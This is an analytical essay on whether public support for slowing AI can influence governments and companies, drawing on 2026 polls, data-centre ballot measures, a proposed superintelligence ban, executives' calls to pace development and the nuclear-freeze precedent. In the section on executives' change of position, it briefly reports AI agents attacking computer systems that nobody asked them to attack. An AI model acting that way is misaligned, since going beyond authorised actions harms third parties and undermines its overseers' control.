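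By contrast, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That sounds much like a pause, yet only 21% chose the temporary ban over standards. The two answers are compatible, because someone could expect the standards to guarantee control, or want more powerful AI that is not yet smarter than humans. But an advocate who cites the 82% as support for a pause is counting many people who chose another option when they were offered a temporary ban.

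Support for banning new local data centres also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters said that companies should not be able to build new ones in their community. That fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow them with AI guardrails, which 47% preferred. AIPI worded the ban identically both times. Among Republicans, support for the ban fell from 49% to 29%. The guardrails did not cover water or electricity, which Jones's respondents have mentioned increasingly often when explaining their views on AI, so people with those objections had little reason to change their answer.

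AIPI gives its margin of error as 4.2 points, although a simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of only 3.1. It does not explain the calculation, but uneven weighting would widen the margin, because counting some people's answers much more than others' makes the result as imprecise as one from a smaller sample. Statisticians estimate the size of that smaller sample, called the effective sample size, by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. If half of the 1,007 had a weight of 0.7 and the other half 1.3, the effective sample size would be about 924.

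AIPI's margin of error of 4.2 points implies an effective sample of only about 540, so weighting may have removed nearly half of the poll's information. AIPI weighted people by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to those who failed attention checks. The 45-point lead of standards over the temporary ban is large enough to withstand this loss of precision, but the nine-point lead of regulated data centres over a prohibition is only slightly more than its margin of error of nearly eight points.

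### Polls with a purpose

In March 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, attacked a different sponsored poll. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* accuses Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, of writing questions to get the answers it wanted. In one, people had to choose between helping workers at some cost to technology companies' profits and giving companies incentives that let them profit "while eliminating jobs". Another described the economy as "already rigged for the elite", and 64% agreed. Blue Rose also tested an advertisement that said AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF finds no credible basis for that figure. ITIF also says the last slide shows that the purpose was to find the messages that most increase support for Democrats.

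These are good reasons not to treat the answers as a measure of what people want from AI policy. But none of the questions ITIF quotes is about the pace of development, and ITIF accepts that the public's anxieties are real. Separately from the Blue Rose poll, Pew and AP-NORC, which do not campaign for slower AI, asked plainly about the pace and found that majorities thought it was too fast.

AIPI has an interest in the answers too. It reports that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and that the results were close. This is some reassurance about AIPI's panel, but YouGov's poll would have repeated any slant in the wording. Changing the wording is a better test for that. According to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, when AIPI added detail to its 2023 question about slowing or speeding up AI, support for slowing down stayed at 72% while support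 for speeding up rose from 8% to 15%.

AIPI's 2026 results suit its current message that the public prefers mandatory standards to both no regulation and a ban. They therefore don't deserve extra trust just because they are awkward for people who want a pause. Polls by neutral organisations are mostly about speed and rules, so the evidence on how a pause fares against other restrictions comes largely from AIPI and FLI, which both campaign on AI.

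### How deep the opinions go

In some polls, almost half of American adults support a ban on factory farming, although most of them still eat animal products. Sceptics suspect that people likewise agree with the vague idea of slowing AI when asked, but would not back a real policy. Other researchers who tried to replicate the factory-farming result found only about 15% support.

One reply is that respondents would give up less under an AI pause than under a ban on factory farming. The ban would make food they buy every week more expensive or harder to find, whereas a pause on more powerful AI would leave them with the chatbots they already use. People may also feel more pressure to say they object to animal cruelty than to say they want AI paused.

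Rethink Priorities tested for a related pressure by asking people how many others thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, since people who are embarrassed by a belief may still attribute it to others. About 9% of respondents held this view themselves, and the average guess was that 18% of the population did. If anything, this suggests people understate their fears, though they may have misjudged everyone else. The test was also about extinction, and people might answer less frankly about a pause.

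People would give up little under a pause, which makes their support for it more believable, but they also agree easily to things that seem to require no sacrifice. A pause would have drawbacks, such as later medical advances and slower economic growth, which are harder to picture than a more expensive dinner.

Support for AIPI's temporary ban fell by a similar amount, from 63% to 21%, once voters could choose standards instead. But most voters preferred another restriction on AI companies, and only 8% chose no regulation over that restriction. If support for restraint were as shallow as support for banning factory farms seems to be, far more of them should have chosen no regulation.

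Rethink Priorities also warned that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot about something they have never considered. Such answers should have little connection with people's other beliefs, but in the Rethink Priorities survey, people who worried more about AI were more likely to support a pause, and those who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. Jones had respondents rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and each extra point went with about 0.2 more support for AI development, on a scale from −3 to +3. The most and least cautious people therefore differed by about two points. About 70% also wrote an explanation of their answer, although they could leave it blank. These people seem to have real attitudes to AI, even if they have not thought about the details of a pause.

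People can hold a real opinion about an issue and still care very little about it. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. Yet soon afterwards, Pauketat and colleagues found that people generally agreed that AI safety was one of the most important issues in the world. Respondents could agree with that statement without saying which other issues mattered less.

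In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, and 15% expected it to become less important. This is a forecast about politics, which people could make without caring much about AI themselves. In the surveys discussed here, neither AIPI nor the other pollsters asked respondents to rank AI against issues such as prices, health care or immigration.

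## Whether majority opinion can slow AI

The advocates' third and fourth premises are that a public wish for slower AI can influence governments, and that governments could act on that wish. Events in 2026 tested both premises.

### Governments and the call for a pause

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats seen as possible presidential candidates whether they supported Senator Sanders's call for AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". According to its article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, only one answered directly, about half never replied and nobody endorsed a halt. Hardly anyone criticised the idea either. Former Chicago mayor Rahm Emanuel came closest, saying that a pause was fine, "but then what?" The Democrats may have thought it risky to take either side.

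Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is broader than usual because it includes AI that only matches humans. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

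It has not become law, although Data for Progress found 68% support for it. If Congress does not pass it by early January, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of Congress in November, as Chow reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), but a president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

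President Trump seems very unlikely to support slowing AI. When reporters asked him about it in September, he said the United States led China and he wanted to keep it that way. He blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

His refusal counts against the third premise, at least for now, but not against the fourth. In June his own administration banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that the White House had to use export-control law because there was no AI safety law to use. The ban kept finished models off the market but did not stop anyone from training new ones. Still, a government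 that can withdraw a leading company's best products at short notice has some means of slowing AI, and in this case it needed no new legislation.

### Data centres on the ballot

Politicians have moved much faster on data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. In late 2025 Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on building them, and most Democrats who were asked rejected the idea. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), opinion on data centres shifted in three trackers in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By August the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania wanted a pause on new data centres, as did the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio.

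New York went further in July and imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centres, which lasts up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). It applies to those that draw 50 megawatts or more (Stanciuc, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*, 2026). The state government acted within about five months of the change in national opinion, which is the best evidence so far for the third premise.

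Local voters were even more one-sided in November. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counts 41 local measures, of which the side opposing development won 40. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47, of which that side won 46, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. The exception in both lists is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects. The places that held these votes were not a random sample of the country, because many had a contested project or a local campaign. But the opposition extends well beyond them, since 76% of voters in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their community, as did 62% of Republicans.

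It is harder to tell whether the issue affected votes for candidates. Lundry gathers results from NBC and Associated Press exit polls and from a TrueDot survey, paid for by OpenAI, of 1,952 registered voters. Mills reports a figure from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
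| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Positions influenced the vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove the vote | 1% |

TrueDot split its sample at random, so the 24-point gap between the halves comes from how the question was asked. People who were first given the chance to say that data centres had not mattered often said so, while many of those asked only how much data centres had mattered said they had played some part. The 56% in NBC's poll probably has the same weakness. In that poll, 90% also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

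The election results are no clearer. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, possibly because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) classes 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) as AI "boosters". That means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also close to 87%, boosters were about as likely to lose as other Republicans.

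AI therefore decided few votes, although Cygnal's respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies. A politician could conclude from this that restricting AI is electorally safe, but not that ignoring it would lose votes. Well-funded groups opposing regulation did not make restriction politically risky. Leading the Future, a network backed by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, began with about $100 million, but Chow reports that such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

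People can also oppose a data centre without wanting slower AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centres nationally, 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least 25% therefore opposed one in their town but did not oppose them nationally, and a company could satisfy those people by building somewhere else.

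If companies build their data centers elsewhere, AI development may hardly slow. Lichtenberg cites Data Center Watch's count of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Delays on that scale could limit the computing power available to AI companies, especially if more states follow New York. But some of those projects may only have moved or started late, so the count can't be used to calculate how many months AI progress was delayed.

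### The executives' change of position

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which was hard to reconcile with his January view that substantially slowing AI was untenable. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He still thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but he argued that even a year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

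His main rivals agreed within hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed working through but that "the direction is correct".

None of them promised to slow down alone. Amodei's plan has three steps:

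1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. Competition law, for example, may forbid rivals to agree to slow down.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

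*Pacing the Frontier* took a similar position in July 2026. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself.

This changes what the two sides disagree about. The heads of the leading companies now agree with the advocates that people can choose the pace of AI, but they say the choice has to be collective. To see why that matters, suppose each company values racing ahead while its rivals slow down at 4, everyone slowing down at 3, everyone racing at 2, and slowing down alone at 1. Each will race whatever the others do, so they all end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is a rule with penalties. If the companies are frightened enough to value a common slowdown at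 4 and racing ahead at 3, each will slow down as long as it trusts the others to do the same. They then mainly need a way to check on one another, which Amodei's first step would provide.

Sceptics doubt that the executives are frightened. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies use to keep out competitors. He also said the companies could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump called the whole thing a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them.

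The two criticisms are hard to reconcile, since rules that protect a company from competition are unlikely to ruin it. Sacks's challenge is the more serious one, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse it even if its fears were sincere, so refusal is weak evidence of bad faith. Lobbying against a law that bound it and all its rivals equally would be stronger evidence.

Public opinion may have contributed to the executives' change of mind. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, the polls had some effect on the companies before they had much on Congress. But Amodei's stated reasons are about the technology, and the attack by OpenAI's agents would have alarmed the companies whatever the public thought.

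### Rivals abroad

Even if Americans persuaded their own government to slow AI, they would have no vote over what China does. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, and that if they slowed further, Chinese projects would "pull ahead".

British opinion looks much like American opinion. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans, and 87% favoured making developers prove their systems safe before release. In a larger survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published that March, 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. In September 2026 a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. But Britain has few of the companies that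 would need to slow down, so its main influence would be diplomatic.

Chinese opinion of AI seems much more favorable than American opinion, though it is hard to measure. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reports Ipsos polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, compared with 39% of Americans, thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population. The poll question was also about AI products, not the pace of AI development. Majority opinion might have little effect in China, because the government does not have to win elections.

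Beijing's statements make a treaty look less likely. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". But Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in the article, said that Xi Jinping wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of the most advanced models, though an agreement was "a long way" off.

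Advocates of a pause answer that a treaty needs only a few countries and a means of enforcement, which computer chips could provide. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Governments could in principle track where the chips go, much as inspectors track enriched uranium. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

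The two halves of that policy may conflict. Forlini reports that people in China see the calls for a slowdown as another attempt to preserve America's lead, like the existing limits on chip exports. Amodei still wants those limits, but they make China less likely to believe that the aim of a slowdown is safety. China could also build its own chip industry, and the limits give it a reason to do so faster. Contrary to the claim that governments have no means of slowing AI, they can restrict the chip supply, but this may not work for long.

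### The nuclear freeze

Americans have tried before to slow a race with a rival power by winning over the public. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons in a way each could verify. Polls over the next few years commonly found that about 70% of Americans supported it. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982, and that year freeze referendums passed in nine of the ten states that held them.

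In May 1983 the House of Representatives voted 278 to 149 for a nonbinding resolution calling for a mutual and verifiable nuclear freeze. Later that month it voted to fund a new nuclear missile, the MX, and in October the Senate rejected a similar freeze measure. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported it. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a freeze, but they agreed in 1987 to eliminate all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and in 1991 to cut their long-range arsenals, which went further than a freeze would have.

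A sceptic can point out that the freeze campaign had a majority about as large as the one for slowing AI, and a mass movement that slowing AI has never had, but still did not get a freeze. Support also fell sharply when pollsters said that the Soviet Union might cheat or keep an advantage, and many voters who liked the idea evidently cared more about other issues in 1984.

An advocate of slowing AI can reply that the United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, did eventually restrain nuclear weapons, which both considered vital to their survival. Historians disagree about how much public campaigning contributed. Lawrence Wittner, who has written a history of the disarmament movement, argues that public pressure pushed Reagan towards negotiation. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

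Even if Wittner is right, the first treaty came about five years after the largest demonstrations. That delay was tolerable for arsenals that already existed, but it would be a far more serious problem for AI, because companies could train several generations of models in the meantime, and Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months. Verification would also be harder, since satellite photographs can show missile silos but not what a data centre is computing. The freeze is therefore a better precedent for an eventual agreement than for slowing AI in time.

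### How a belief in futility could sustain itself

Earlier critics of inevitability argued that the idea makes people passive. For that to keep the pace of AI high, several things have to happen:

1. People who want slower AI think that nothing can be done, or that few others agree with them.
2. They therefore do not campaign, donate, write to politicians or vote on the issue.
3. Politicians see little pressure and put their effort elsewhere.
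4. Companies continue at the same pace, which seems to confirm that nothing could be done.

Many people hold the first belief. Majorities in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected expert-level and superhuman AI. A CBS/YouGov poll in May 2026 found that two thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). Pew's February results imply that at least 30% of adults both thought AI was advancing too quickly and had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it.

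It is less clear whether people also underestimate how many others agree with them. The best evidence comes from climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but Americans on average guessed between 37% and 43%. In an experiment by Andre and colleagues, telling Americans how many others were trying to fight climate change led them to donate more to the cause, so mistaken beliefs about other people can reduce action. The closest evidence on AI points the other way, since Rethink Priorities' respondents overestimated how many others feared extinction. But that was a minority view, and people often overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. A survey asking people to guess how many others want AI slowed would be a better test.

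Some direct evidence supports the third step. Axios reports that many politicians had championed data centres because they reasoned that, if companies were going to build the technology anyway, it might as well help their constituents. Believing in inevitability gave them a reason to speed up construction, which is more than the mechanism requires.

The backlash against data centres suggests that the loop can also run in reverse. In TrueDot's survey, 28% of voters said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the facilities themselves, so feeling ignored may have driven some people to the polls instead of keeping them at home. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned four rezonings for a data centre by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before. Each visible success makes the next campaign seem less hopeless,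 which may help explain how a moratorium that most Democrats had rejected became law in New York in well under a year. Lichtenberg warns that such cascades can make agreement look wider than it is, because people copy what others appear to believe.

However, data centres are an easier target than the pace of AI. Residents can see the site, know which council to petition and can win without help from elsewhere. Someone who wants AI models to improve more slowly has no equivalent vote to cast. If they don't campaign because they believe China would not slow down, they may be right, and more local support would not change that.
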